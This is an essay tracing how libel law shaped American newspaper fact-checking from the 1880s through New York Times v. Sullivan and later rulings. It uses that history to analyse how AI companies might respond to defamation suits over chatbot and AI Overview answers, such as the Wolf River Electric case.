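# How libel risk shaped journalistic verification, and what it predicts for AI labs

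## How libel law works and where AI answers meet it

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company, and libel is defamation in writing. American newspapers have faced waves of libel suits since the 1880s. They developed much of their checking process in response, including libel editors, lawyers who read copy before it goes to print, and bureaus that handle corrections. Since 2023, companies that run AI chatbots and AI search have faced similar suits over what their systems write about people.

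In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, found an AI Overview (the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results) saying that the state was suing their company over deceptive sales practices. The Minnesota attorney general had never sued it. An AI company that fears the next suit over such an answer might make its answers more accurate, make them vaguer, or stop answering questions about small businesses at all. Newspapers under libel pressure faced the same choice, and they left a long record of what they did.

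### The elements of a claim and the three standards of fault

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a ruling on another suit over AI output, Judge Adams (2026) set out what a plaintiff in Delaware must allege: (1) the statement was defamatory, (2) it was published, (3) it referred to the plaintiff, (4) the recipient could understand it as damaging, and (5) there was an injury. "Published" here means only that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject.

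Wolf River's complaint fits these elements closely. The summary named the company and accused it of tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees, and customers read it. According to the complaint, as excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer pulled out of a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

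The words must also read as a statement of fact. Google has argued that its Overviews are only starting points for further research. A federal judge in Illinois rejected that argument at an early stage of a suit by the author Jimmy Keene. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) recounts the judge's reasoning that an ordinary person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts.

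The remaining element is fault, where the law has changed most. Suppose a newspaper had printed the sentence "Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General."

Under strict liability, the American rule until the 1960s, the newspaper is in serious trouble. Barbas (2021), in *The Press and Libel Before New York Times v. Sullivan*, explains that a plaintiff only had to produce the derogatory statement and show that it could hurt a reputation. Courts presumed that the statement was false. The publisher could escape liability by proving it true in every detail or by showing that it fell under one of a few narrow privileges. Taking care was no defense, so a reporter who had telephoned the attorney general's office and received a wrong answer from a clerk would have cost the paper just as much as one who had made the story up.

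The Supreme Court began to dismantle that rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Private people and companies now usually have to show negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take the care a reasonable publisher would have taken. The reporter misled by the clerk therefore now has a good defense. Wolf River would probably count as a private plaintiff, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprinted New York Times report. On a matter of public concern, it would generally have to prove both that the sentence was false and that the publisher was negligent. Against a newspaper this looks easy. Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), goes through the four web pages that the Overview cited. One of them, a 2022 article from the local outlet KROC News, named the firms the attorney general had sued. Any reporter who read it would have seen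 that Wolf River was not among them.

Carelessness is harder to identify when no reporter wrote the false statement. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer and lost in 2025, in part because he offered no testimony, documents or expert report to show negligence, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A plaintiff in that position has to criticize the company's process, including how it tested its model, what error rate it accepted and what it did with complaints.

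Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite has little to do with it. If a court classed Wolf River as a public figure, a newspaper whose reporter had skimmed the KROC article and honestly misread it would win. As Adams explains, the proof must be clear and convincing, and when the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must tie that knowledge or recklessness to the people responsible for the publication. A plaintiff can identify those people at a newspaper, but nobody at Google had read the sentence about Wolf River before a searcher did. Warnings matter so much in AI cases because once the company receives a letter identifying the falsehood, somebody there can be said to know about it.

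### How a language model comes to write a false statement

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and AI Overviews, writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Engineers train it on a very large amount of text. At each point in that text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

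No step in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. For a fact that appears thousands of times in the training text, the most probable continuation is usually also the true one. But a solar installer in a small Minnesota town may appear only a few times. The model can then predict very poorly which company belongs in a sentence about solar companies and attorneys general, even though it has learned how such sentences are usually written. The sentence is equally fluent whether or not it names the right company. When a model presents a false sentence like this as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

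The Walters case fits the category that *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls pure fabrication. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the summary named Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit, as a defendant accused of embezzlement.

Many of the errors that lead to lawsuits, though, attribute to one person facts that are true of another. Haynes Boone describes a suit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist, after Microsoft's Bing attributed to him the eighteen-year sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation. It can happen even when the software has the right documents. The Overviews about Keene said he had been sentenced to life without parole, but linked to a Wikipedia page that mentioned no such sentence. Keene had worked as a prison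 informant against a suspected serial killer, and the life sentence seems very likely to be that man's.

Wolf River's case probably belongs here too. There was a real lawsuit, and Google's search found real reports of it. Wolf River Electric says that two of the four cited pages never mention the company. It doesn't say this about a third, a Star Tribune article on homeowners hit with hidden solar fees, and objects only that the article contains none of the specific accusations. If that article does mention Wolf River, the model may have connected the company to a lawsuit described in another document because both documents covered the same subject. This is a guess, since the complaint cannot show what happened inside Google's system, but it would explain why the false answer was so detailed.

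A lab can change how a model is trained, change how it retrieves information, or block its answer. Truthfulness training aims to make a model state what is true and signal uncertainty. One result is abstention, in which the model answers "I don't know" because its confidence is too low. Scoring that gives no credit for abstention trains the model to guess. Retrieval grounding has the model fetch documents and base its answer on them, usually with citations. The products that gave the Wolf River and Keene answers already used it. A refusal, unlike an abstention, depends on the kind of request and not on whether the model could have answered correctly. A rule against discussing lawsuits involving named businesses would have blocked the Wolf River answer, but it would also have blocked a correct answer about the companies that Minnesota did sue. Refusing a request that the system could have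 answered lawfully and accurately is called over-refusal.

### Check, reword or withhold

A publisher worried about a sentence can make it safer in three ways: check it, reword it, or cut the passage. To check the Wolf River sentence, an editor could call the attorney general's office, then either publish a correct story or drop it. The editor could instead reword the sentence to "The attorney general sued several solar companies in 2022," which is true and libels nobody at Wolf River.

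Rewording a claim can reduce legal risk without better informing the reader, so it deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Barbas lists two old protections that applied to particular forms of writing. One covered reports of legislative and judicial proceedings. The other, fair comment, covered honest opinion on public affairs if the underlying facts were true. A writer who puts a claim into one of those forms may be describing the evidence more exactly, or may only be seeking legal protection. The same doubt applies to a chatbot's "some sources suggest" and to the small-print warning that AI can make mistakes.

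A little arithmetic shows when a publisher that cares only about its own costs will pick each course. Let the sentence be worth *v* to the publisher, let *p* be the chance that it leads to a libel bill of size *L*, and let a check costing *c* bring that chance down to *q*. Checking is cheaper than printing blind when

*c* < (*p* − *q*)*L*

and it is better than silence only when

*v* > *c* + *qL*.

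Suppose a libel claim over a sentence would cost the publisher $50,000, and a $200 check cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The check saves $450 in expected cost, so it pays for itself. But the publisher still bears $250 in expected cost, $200 for the check and $50 for the remaining risk, so it will print the sentence only if doing so is worth more than that. It would cut a sentence worth $100, even a true one. The calculation leaves out the sentence's value to readers, since they rarely know what they missed and cannot sue over it. When fear of a suit keeps lawful, often true, speech from being published, lawyers call it the chilling effect.

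So liability leads publishers to make a statement accurate when checks are cheap and effective and they badly want to publish it, and to leave it out when checks are expensive or the statement matters little to the business. A newspaper can justify paying a lawyer to spend an afternoon on a front-page investigation. A single chatbot answer about a local contractor earns almost nothing, so an AI company could justify checking it rather than leaving it out only if the check were automatic and cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

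### When the comparison with newspapers holds

Libel suits could shape newspapers because four conditions held. A plaintiff could identify the publisher and sue it. The text was final before publication, so somebody could review it. The people defamed generally found out. And the costs of a suit reached those who decided what to print. AI companies meet these conditions to very different degrees.

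There is little doubt that the AI company is the one to sue, even if the individual whose state of mind matters under actual malice is not easy to identify. In the United States, Section 230 shields online services from liability for content other people supply, but Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect text an AI generates. In Germany, according to Techdirt's *liability* page, a Munich court treated an AI Overview as Google's own content after it wrongly tied two publishing companies to scams. Forrester counts two German courts that now take this position. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion in the Starbuck case, that an AI output can be defamatory.

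The comparison between newspapers and AI labs is weakest on review before release. Big-city newspapers in the late nineteenth century put out as many as six or seven editions a day, and an editor could read every one first. A chatbot composes its answer after the question arrives, so no employee or lawyer at the lab reads it before the user does. The lab can inspect the training, the retrieval system and a sample of outputs, and it can run automatic filters on the rest. Corrections are harder for the same reason. Wolf River Electric reproduces several answers to different searches, each worded differently but repeating the same false claim of a lawsuit. Google therefore had to suppress the association between the name and the lawsuit in any wording, while a newspaper can retract a specific sentence. A Google spokesman told the New York Times that the company had acted quickly once it learned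 of the problem, but The Star reports that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" was still producing the claim that week.

Whether victims of libel find out depends on the product. Every reader of a newspaper edition gets the same words, and the subject can buy a copy. Courts even presume that somebody read an article in a circulating periodical (cited in Adams). An AI Overview is fairly similar, because many people run the same search, but Wolf River's sales staff found out only when they asked customers why they were cancelling. Someone defamed in a private chatbot conversation has much less evidence. Robert Starbuck, the activist in the Delaware case, had to rely partly on Google's own AI to show how many users had received false statements about him. It gave a figure of 2,843,917, which Google called unreliable. Most people defamed in a chat window will presumably never hear of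 it, and a lab that expects few complaints has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

Even in the press, libel costs did not always reach decision-makers directly. Abraham (2025) points out in *Free Speech, Breathing Space, and Liability Insurance* that insurance can pay both the damages a publisher owes and the legal costs of suits it wins, and he complains that legal scholars have mostly ignored this when arguing about whether libel law deters speech. AI companies face claims large enough to get attention, but even the $110 million or more that Wolf River is seeking from Google is a small fraction of Google's revenue. The engineers who choose a training objective may never see the legal budget. The lawyers are more likely to contact a product manager, who has the easiest remedy because he or she can switch off a category of answers in an afternoon.

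## 1880 to 1945: newspapers build checking systems to avoid libel suits

Libel suits against American newspapers multiplied after 1880. According to Barbas, two trade journals reported more than 1,400 libel actions between 1884 and 1899, with a record 300 in 1895. The Chicago Times once faced twenty-four suits at the same time, six of them from city council members. Unlike the engineers at an AI company, the publishers who decided what to print also paid the legal bills.

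The papers had given people plenty to sue over. Readership grew by 400 percent between 1870 and 1900, and publishers competed for readers with gossip and stories about murders and affairs. Some paid reporters by the word, which rewarded invention, and papers printed so many editions a day that even honest reporters had little time to check names. Many of the suits, perhaps most, came from ordinary people who had appeared in a crime report or a gossip column, although editors liked to blame politicians out for revenge.

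Those people could now afford to sue, because from the 1870s lawyers increasingly worked for contingency fees. They charged nothing up front and kept between 5 and 50 percent of whatever the client won. Newspapers complained that some lawyers read the paper every day looking for a sentence to sue over.

Publishers won most of the cases that went to trial, but defending a case was expensive even when they won. The Philadelphia Times spent more than $20,000 on libel defense over thirteen years in which it won every case. In 1895 the Denver Republican lost a $650 verdict and paid its lawyers about $25,000. When most of the bill was legal fees, a publisher paid much of it whether or not the story was true. Checking a story might win a suit without preventing it, but removing the person's name would usually prevent it. So from the start, publishers' incentive to avoid suits differed somewhat from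 their incentive to be accurate.

The American Newspaper Publishers Association also campaigned for looser libel rules from the 1880s, but judges hardly changed them. Publishers who wanted fewer suits had to make changes in their own newsrooms.

### One false story, fifty-five defendants

The most famous libel suits of the period were over a story that almost none of the defendants had reported themselves. On August 11, 1903, three Chicago papers reported that Annie Oakley, the sharpshooter from Buffalo Bill's Wild West show, had gone to jail for stealing a man's trousers to buy cocaine. The woman in jail was an impostor. Oakley, whose legal name was Annie Butler, was on vacation in New Jersey. Two wire services, which sold news by telegraph to subscribing papers, sent the story across the country (File, 2013, *'Bad' News Travels Fast*).

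She sued fifty-five newspapers. File's list of them runs from the Scranton Truth to the New Orleans Times-Democrat and includes papers with many different owners, although Barbas describes them all as part of William Randolph Hearst's chain. Wire copy connected them. A paper in Scranton subscribed to a wire service because it had no reporter in Chicago, and its editors usually printed what arrived without checking it. The telegraph editor of the Cincinnati Post said in court that the item was interesting because the person was famous.

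People closer to the story did check it. A reporter for the Chicago American questioned the woman in her cell about the Wild West show and came away satisfied. A wire service manager in Cleveland asked a reporter in Chicago to follow up, and he confirmed the story with a police inspector before sending it out. But these checks established only that a woman calling herself Annie Oakley was in jail. Apparently nobody asked Butler, who by the next day was writing to newspapers to deny the story. Dozens of editors then relied on the same mistaken identification. The Scranton Truth copied its version from the Philadelphia Press after the Press had published a retraction.

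Under strict liability, each of those papers had committed its own libel. The defendants argued that they had relied on a normally trustworthy service, but judges mostly answered that this might reduce punitive damages and could not excuse the publication. In her first three years of litigation, Butler collected more than $42,000 from twenty-seven suits. The verdicts ranged from six cents against a paper in Elmira, New York, to $27,500 against one in Chicago.

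The damages a newspaper paid depended little on how careful it had been. In 1892, another wire story falsely accused a businessman named Tyndale Palmer of cheating his employer out of $440,000. Palmer sued hundreds of newspapers that had printed it just as carelessly. Juries often gave him almost nothing, such as the six and a quarter cents he won in Pittsburgh, because he was a stranger in the towns where he sued.

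File finds that few papers, if any, changed their practices because of these suits. Publishers lobbied instead for laws that would combine all the suits over one story into a single case. They subscribed to the wires for fast, cheap news, and probably saw that verifying each item by telegram would make it slow and expensive. Without the wires, they would have had little national news to print. Heavy liability in this case did not make papers more accurate or stop them from printing wire stories, since the defendants could hope to shift the cost by changing the law.

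### How a newspaper vetted its own copy

Newspapers did far more to check the stories their own staff wrote. Barbas describes a system that developed piece by piece between the 1880s and the 1930s. Late in that period, a story at a large paper would have passed through most of it.

The checking systems began with warnings. Reporters were told in a 1907 manual that the worst thing they could do was involve their paper in a libel suit. H. L. Mencken, later a famous critic, recalled that his first editors told him to verify reports where he could and to take care with names, ages, addresses and figures. Getting these details right helped prevent libel, since a wrong address in a burglary story could accuse an innocent man with the same name as the suspect. Reporters could also consult the classic libel handbook that Henry Sackett, the New York Tribune's libel lawyer, wrote in 1885. The University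 of Missouri's first journalism curriculum included a course on newspaper law.

The city editor, who ran local and crime news, then read the story for libel. After that it went to copy editors, who had orders to mark suspicious articles for destruction. The St. Louis Republic gave each copy editor a card of libel warnings, headed "Look At This Every Day," to keep in a vest pocket.

By the 1930s many reporters also worked under a rule that they could assert nothing about a person's conduct or character without a permanent record that the paper could produce in court. If two contractors said a building inspector took bribes, the reporter still needed a canceled check, a letter or a transcript.

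In 1937 about half of New York's nine major newspapers had lawyers review copy as the last check, and three had them vet the whole paper. The lawyer read the first edition each day and sometimes killed a story. More often he asked for proof of a statement or changed its wording so that it became an opinion or fell under a legal privilege. If the contractors had testified in court, the story about the inspector might run as a report of their testimony.

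The rule requiring written proof made sense while newspapers bore the burden of proof, but it tested whether a newspaper could prove a claim, not whether the claim was true. It would probably have allowed the Oakley story, because a Chicago police court had presumably recorded the name the prisoner gave. It would also have blocked a true account of bribery from witnesses who were afraid to sign anything. A newsroom that followed the rule strictly would print fewer falsehoods about people, but it would also favor whatever officials had written down.

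### Correction after print and review before it

The New York World tried two remedies, one after the other. In 1913 Ralph Pulitzer, son of the paper's former owner Joseph Pulitzer, and his colleague Isaac White set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play. Every department sent the complaints it received to the Bureau, which prepared a correction if it found a complaint well founded. In its first year the Bureau considered 432 complaints and published 164 corrections, or 38 percent.

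It also kept a card index of the staff members responsible for inaccuracies. Anyone who collected too many cards could expect to be reprimanded, suspended or dismissed. The founders were open about wanting to avoid libel suits, and Barbas quotes their promise that accuracy and fair play would lead writers "safely through the intricate mazes of libel law." Papers in Minneapolis, Sacramento and Philadelphia adopted similar programs.

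The Bureau dealt with errors after the paper had come out. Fabry (2017) points out in *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* that it issued reprimands and apologies but did little to keep errors out of print. The World credited the Bureau with reducing libel suits, and it may have done so, since some people who get a prompt correction will not sue. But in 1924, after the Bureau had operated for eleven years, the World had to pay $108,000 to settle all its pending suits.

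The paper then introduced prepublication review. Over the next seven years it never paid more than $5,500 a year in judgments and settlements, and in most years its expenses were under $1,500. This is the best before-and-after evidence from the period that vetting worked, but the drop looks bigger than it was because the $108,000 cleared a backlog that had built up over an unknown number of years.

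The figures for the World also conflict. Barbas cites another source that puts the paper's average payments at about $5,500 a year between 1910 and 1930. That makes about $110,000 in total, which would leave only $2,000 for all the years other than 1924. Someone may have mistaken the highest annual payment for the average. Payments probably did fall after 1924, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

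### Libel, professional pride and embarrassment

Newspapers had other reasons to become more careful in these years. Readers had turned against the yellow press, the sensational papers of the 1890s, and some wanted laws against false news. Publishers hoped to prevent such laws by regulating themselves. State press associations were adopting ethics codes by 1910, universities were opening journalism schools, and reporters increasingly wanted to belong to a respectable profession.

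Cronin's *Profits, Legitimacy and Public Service* (1992) attributes the rise of standards at New York's newspapers between 1870 and 1920 to seven factors, none of which is libel. They include public protest, the professionalism movement, better-educated editors and a growing mass readership with less taste for scandal.

Barbas treats libel avoidance and professional pride as parts of the same movement, which seems right for the newspapers. Being sued marked a paper as irresponsible, and rivals gladly publicized judgments against it. But some parts of the system make sense only as a response to libel law. Professional ambition alone might have led newspapers to adopt copy editors and accuracy rules, but it probably would not have led them to have lawyers vet stories and reword accusations as opinions, because satisfying an ethics code didn't require that.

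Magazines checked facts more thoroughly than any newspaper, though fear of libel suits was less of a reason. Time hired Nancy Ford as a secretarial assistant in early 1923, when the magazine was starting up. At first she clipped newspaper articles for the writers, but soon she was also verifying names, dates and facts in their finished copy. She telephoned the New York Public Library's information desk constantly and spent press nights at the printer's with a Who's Who, an almanac and a Bible.

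By August 1927 Time had a written checking procedure, which Fabry found in the company's archive. The checker put a colored dot over each word. A red dot meant she had confirmed it in an authoritative source, such as a reference book, and a black dot meant she had confirmed it in a newspaper. A green dot meant she could not check the word or had accepted it on the author's authority. If she couldn't verify something, she and the writer worked out how the sentence should read. Time kept drafts and source material on hand for thirteen weeks.

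The dots recorded how good the evidence for each word was, which the editors who printed the Oakley story had failed to consider. *Time* had a particular need for this because its original business was condensing other publications' reporting into short items (Dickey, 2019, *The Rise and Fall of Facts*).

These accounts of how Time's checking department began don't mention fear of libel. Fabry writes that magazines checked facts to avoid embarrassment. Time also used its checking to sell magazines. *Backward ran*, an art project based on reading every issue from the magazine's first year, describes confirmed facts as Time's main product and notes that Time advertised them in its own pages. A 1938 advertisement in Collier's said that Time had expanded its staff of "researchers and fact-checkers from ten to twenty-two."

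The New Yorker began checking facts rigorously after a threat of legal action. In 1927 the magazine ran a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay that was full of errors, and her mother came to the office and threatened to sue unless it printed a long correction. Dickey calls this a threatened libel suit. *The Original Fact Checkers* (2021) adds another motive, taken from a biography of Harold Ross, the magazine's founder. The New Yorker regularly made fun of mistakes in other publications, and Ross dreaded giving them the chance to do the same to his magazine.

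The threat explains when the checking began, but Ross's fear of ridicule better explains why it went so far. A publisher worried just about lawsuits would check only the accusations. Ross wanted the harmless details right too, because a rival could laugh at any mistake. The Awl's *Joan Crawford Protests* describes how the magazine openly corrected its errors for decades in its letters section, under headings such as "We Stand Corrected."

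### Fewer suits, but not necessarily fewer errors

By the 1920s libel had become a minor problem for most large newspapers. Editor & Publisher, a trade journal, reported in 1937 that prepublication checks had almost eliminated suits at two papers in Boston and two in Washington. The journal was promoting these checks, though, and may well have picked papers where they had succeeded.

The New York Times left better figures, but they don't show that libel suits against it became less frequent. In 1886 one of its editors said that he always had between four and sixteen libel suits on hand. Between 1923 and 1948 the paper was the defendant in eighty-five suits, or about three and a half a year. The editor was counting pending suits, while the later figure counts suits over a period. If a case took three years to end, four to sixteen pending suits would mean only one to five new ones a year. The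 Times printed many more copies by the 1940s, though, so its risk per copy surely fell.

Suits against the Times fell more clearly later. They averaged little more than one a year from 1939 to 1959, so most of the eighty-five must have come before 1939. That timing fits the spread of vetting lawyers in the 1930s better than it fits the older ethics codes. But it also fits an explanation that Harold Cross, the New York Herald Tribune's libel lawyer, gave in 1949. He credited the recent decline partly to accuracy programs and higher ethics, and partly to newspapers having printed less local crime and scandal during the war. A paper that prints less crime news gets fewer suits even if its checking hasn't improved.

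The sums paid to plaintiffs are weak evidence of what vetting achieved. Over thirty years the Times faced claims of $16,344,284 and paid $43,987, about 27 cents for every $100 claimed. Barbas cites a 1922 letter for these amounts, so they may describe an earlier period than the count of eighty-five suits. The ratio could be just as low before vetting was common. In 1883 the Baltimore American reported that it had paid plaintiffs only $500 in fifty suits seeking $2 million, less than 3 cents per $100. Plaintiffs asked for enormous sums in both periods and rarely got them. Neither paper's figure includes legal fees, which were the larger expense throughout.

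Newspapers had also become very good at getting plaintiffs to drop their suits. In the nineteenth century, a lawyer for the Chicago Times described filing motions he knew would fail until the plaintiff was worn out. Later, papers also used investigators, some of them former FBI agents, to dig through plaintiffs' pasts, and many plaintiffs dropped their suits when they found out. Adolph Ochs, the publisher of the New York Times, refused to settle cases just to save money, because he wanted to discourage people from suing in the hope of a quick payment. By one estimate, less than half of one percent of libel suits reached trial.

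A newspaper could get an excellent libel record by being accurate, intimidating people, or libeling those too poor to sue. Vetting probably reduced the number of suits, and the World's experience is hard to explain otherwise. But none of these figures measures how many errors papers made, and the method that best protected a paper from mistaken plaintiffs worked equally well against people it had really wronged. When suits rose again in the 1950s, most large papers still had their lawyers and checking systems, which suggests that the mood of plaintiffs and juries had also mattered a good deal.

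### What editors thought they had lost

Editors and lawyers disagreed about how much readers lost because of vetting. One editor told Zechariah Chafee, a free speech scholar who published a study of the press in 1947, that libel law "works well although it looks bad on paper." Other editors admitted they were timid in covering local news. A managing editor complained that lawyers took the easy way out by ordering stories deleted when some extra work might have made them printable. Lawyers tended to be more positive, and one who vetted a newspaper's copy said he rarely needed to suppress a whole story.

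Leaving out a name to avoid a libel suit can remove the most useful fact in a story. Another lawyer said that the law hardly affected what a paper could say, because with a change of phrasing and without a specific name it "can say the same thing." But if a paper reports that "a local contractor" has been taking deposits and disappearing, its readers still don't know whom to avoid.

Many editors took the risk anyway. Stanley Walker of the New York Herald Tribune thought a paper that never took chances was dead. Carr Van Anda, managing editor of the Times, checked his stories repeatedly for libel but would risk publishing one he felt he owed to his readers. The New Yorker's editors sometimes overruled their lawyers without getting into trouble. When an insurer began offering libel coverage in the 1930s, few publishers bought it, so they evidently did not think the danger was great.

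In 2021 Barbas concluded from such accounts that libel law had required some self-censorship but had left much of the press with broad freedom. Barbas is much gloomier in *The Enduring Significance of New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (2024), a defense of the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling. There Barbas portrays editors as routinely holding back criticism of public officials and says that libel suits drove the World into bankruptcy. The bankruptcy claim is hard to accept, because Barbas found no evidence in the 2021 article that libel had bankrupted any publication, and that article's figures for the World show modest payments in most years.

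The essay is more persuasive when it points out that few newspapers had the Times's money and lawyers. The Times and The New Yorker are among the few publications that kept detailed records of their libel work, so the reassuring accounts come disproportionately from publications that could afford to fight libel suits. Smaller papers had a reputation for greater caution, but that caution is hard to interpret because one of Chafee's sources said that newspapers often used libel as an excuse to drop stories they wanted to avoid for other reasons. Nobody at the time counted the stories that editors cut or that reporters never proposed, and researchers did not try to measure self-censorship systematically until decades later.

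## 1945 to 1991: rising damages, New York Times v. Sullivan and what the fault standard rewards

Libel suits against newspapers increased again in the 1950s, though nobody kept a reliable count. The lawyer for the American Newspaper Publishers Association claimed that they rose by several hundred percent early in the decade, while other lawyers said in 1962 that suits were still rare. Barbas reports both views and has much firmer evidence that verdicts were getting bigger.

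In 1954 a federal jury awarded the writer Quentin Reynolds $175,001 for personal attacks by the right-wing columnist Westbrook Pegler. One dollar was for actual damage, and the rest was punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. In 1962 the radio host John Henry Faulk won $3.5 million, more than he had asked for, from AWARE, a group that blacklisted entertainers as supposed communists. The verdict frightened publishers even though AWARE was not a newspaper. A year later an Atlanta jury awarded $3,060,000 to Wally Butts, a former athletic director at the University of Georgia, against the Saturday Evening Post, which had accused him of fixing a football game. Of that award, $3 million was punitive.

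Vetting could make a libel suit less likely, but it could not limit what a jury awarded. In the earlier example, a $200 fact-check cuts the risk of a claim to 0.1 percent. If the claim would cost $3 million instead of $50,000, the publisher's expected cost, including the fact-check, rises from $250 to $3,200. Many true sentences are worth less than $3,200 to a newspaper.

The old methods of getting rid of plaintiffs were also failing. Newspapers were doing more investigative reporting, so more of the people they offended were officials with a reason to keep fighting. Juries had become generous in all kinds of injury cases, and many jurors disliked the press. Papers that had never vetted their copy began hiring lawyers to do it, and The New Yorker added a lawyer to screen every article.

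At least some of the damages were punishment for skipping checks, though publishers blamed rising damages on greedy plaintiffs and runaway juries. One of the Butts jurors said some of his colleagues had wanted to award even more because the article showed "terrible carelessness in preparation."

### The advertisement that nobody checked

On March 29, 1960, a committee raising money to defend Martin Luther King Jr. bought a full page in the New York Times for about $4,800. Its advertisement, "Heed Their Rising Voices," described violence and intimidation against civil rights protesters in the South. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel. The advertisement did not name him, but he argued that readers would take its references to the police as accusations against him.

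In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan listed the errors in the advertisement at issue. Most were small. The students had sung the national anthem on the steps of the State Capitol, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee." Police had gathered near the Alabama State College campus in large numbers but had not "ringed" it. They had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. four times, not seven. The advertisement also made a more serious false charge, that the authorities had padlocked the college dining hall to starve the students into submission.

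The Times could have caught some of the advertisement's errors by checking its own files, which held news stories about several of the events, but nobody did. The manager who approved the advertisement testified that he had no reason to doubt it and that it carried the names of many well-known people. Barbas writes in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, an essay on the history of the case, that the failure to check went against the paper's established policy of vetting copy for accuracy.

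Under Alabama law the Times had to prove the advertisement true in every particular, so overstating the number of arrests by three was enough to defeat the defense of truth. The judge told the jury to presume malice and injury. About 35 copies of the paper had reached Montgomery County, and none of Sullivan's witnesses testified that they had believed the charges against him. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he sought. Brennan noted that this was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law, and that a second jury had awarded another $500,000 over the same advertisement.

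By 1964 Southern officials had seventeen suits pending against news organizations, for a total of $288 million. The Times's lawyers ordered its staff to stay out of Alabama, and Barbas points out that the paper then had no reporter there during critical years of the civil rights movement. Sullivan had also sued four Black ministers whose names the committee had added to the advertisement without asking them. To collect the judgment, the authorities towed away Ralph Abernathy's Buick and auctioned Solomon Seay's farmland.

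A clerk could have corrected the number of arrests in an afternoon by checking news clippings. The correction probably would not have prevented the suit, because Sullivan objected to any suggestion that his police had mistreated protesters, and the officials suing the Times wanted it to stop covering the subject. The paper could protect itself much more reliably by keeping its reporters out of Alabama, so heavy liability suppressed a good deal of coverage and did little to improve accuracy.

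### Why truth was not a sufficient defense

The Court unanimously threw out the verdict. Alabama had argued, in effect, that honest critics had nothing to fear because they could always prove their statements true. Brennan answered that a critic might be right and still stay quiet because he doubted he could prove it in court or could not afford to try.

He borrowed an argument from an earlier case about a bookseller. If a state can jail booksellers for stocking obscene books they haven't read, they will tend to sell only books they have inspected, and their customers will lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. Like a bookseller and unlike a newspaper editor, an AI company distributes far more text than its staff could read.

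Brennan concluded that some false statements are inevitable in free debate and that speakers need "breathing space." A public official could therefore win damages over criticism of his official conduct only by proving actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The Supreme Court held that the Times was at most negligent in failing to check the advertisement against its own files. The stories in those files did not show that the Times "knew" the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have that knowledge themselves.

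### What later rulings made of checking

In *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed that the U.S. Supreme Court decide whether a publisher deserved protection largely by how well it had checked its story. Public figures who were not officials would win if they could show an extreme departure from the standards of investigation that responsible publishers normally followed. This would have made the industry's own routines the legal standard. Most of the justices preferred to extend the actual malice rule to public figures. Butts won under either test because the evidence showed that the *Saturday Evening Post* had been reckless, but he kept only $460,000 of his award. Barbas thinks that even this reduced award contributed to the magazine's closure in 1969.

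A year later the Court made clear how little checking the rule required. In June 1962 Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read on television answers that a union member named Albin had given him. The answers falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from the union's president. The state's highest court found St. Amant reckless because he had relied only on Albin's affidavit, knew nothing about the matter himself and had not asked the people in the union office who might have known.

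The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Justice Byron White wrote that to prove recklessness, a plaintiff has to show that the publisher "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement. It is not enough to show that a prudent person would have investigated. But White added that a publisher would have trouble claiming good faith if he had invented the story, relied wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call, or ignored obvious reasons to distrust his source.

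Justice Abe Fortas dissented. He thought St. Amant had a duty to check such a serious accusation. If St. Amant had made a good-faith attempt to do so, Fortas would have protected him from liability even though the accusation was false. That rule would have given speakers a clear legal reward for checking.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) set a different rule for private plaintiffs. The case began when a Chicago lawyer sued a right-wing magazine that had falsely portrayed him as a communist. The U.S. Supreme Court let each state choose its own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as it did not impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence. The Court rejected strict liability because requiring publishers to guarantee every fact might lead to "intolerable self-censorship." It also held that private plaintiffs who proved only negligence had to show actual injury and could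 not collect punitive damages.

These rulings made the publisher's state of mind central to many cases, so plaintiffs wanted to examine it. Anthony Herbert, a retired Army officer who had accused his superiors of covering up war crimes, sued CBS over a 1973 *60 Minutes* report that he said portrayed him as a liar. His lawyers questioned the producer, Barry Lando, on and off for more than a year, and the transcript ran to 2,903 pages. Lando answered questions about what he had learned but refused to discuss what he had concluded about his sources or what he had said to colleagues. He would not say, for example, whether he had decided that he did not need to talk to a certain captain before the broadcast.

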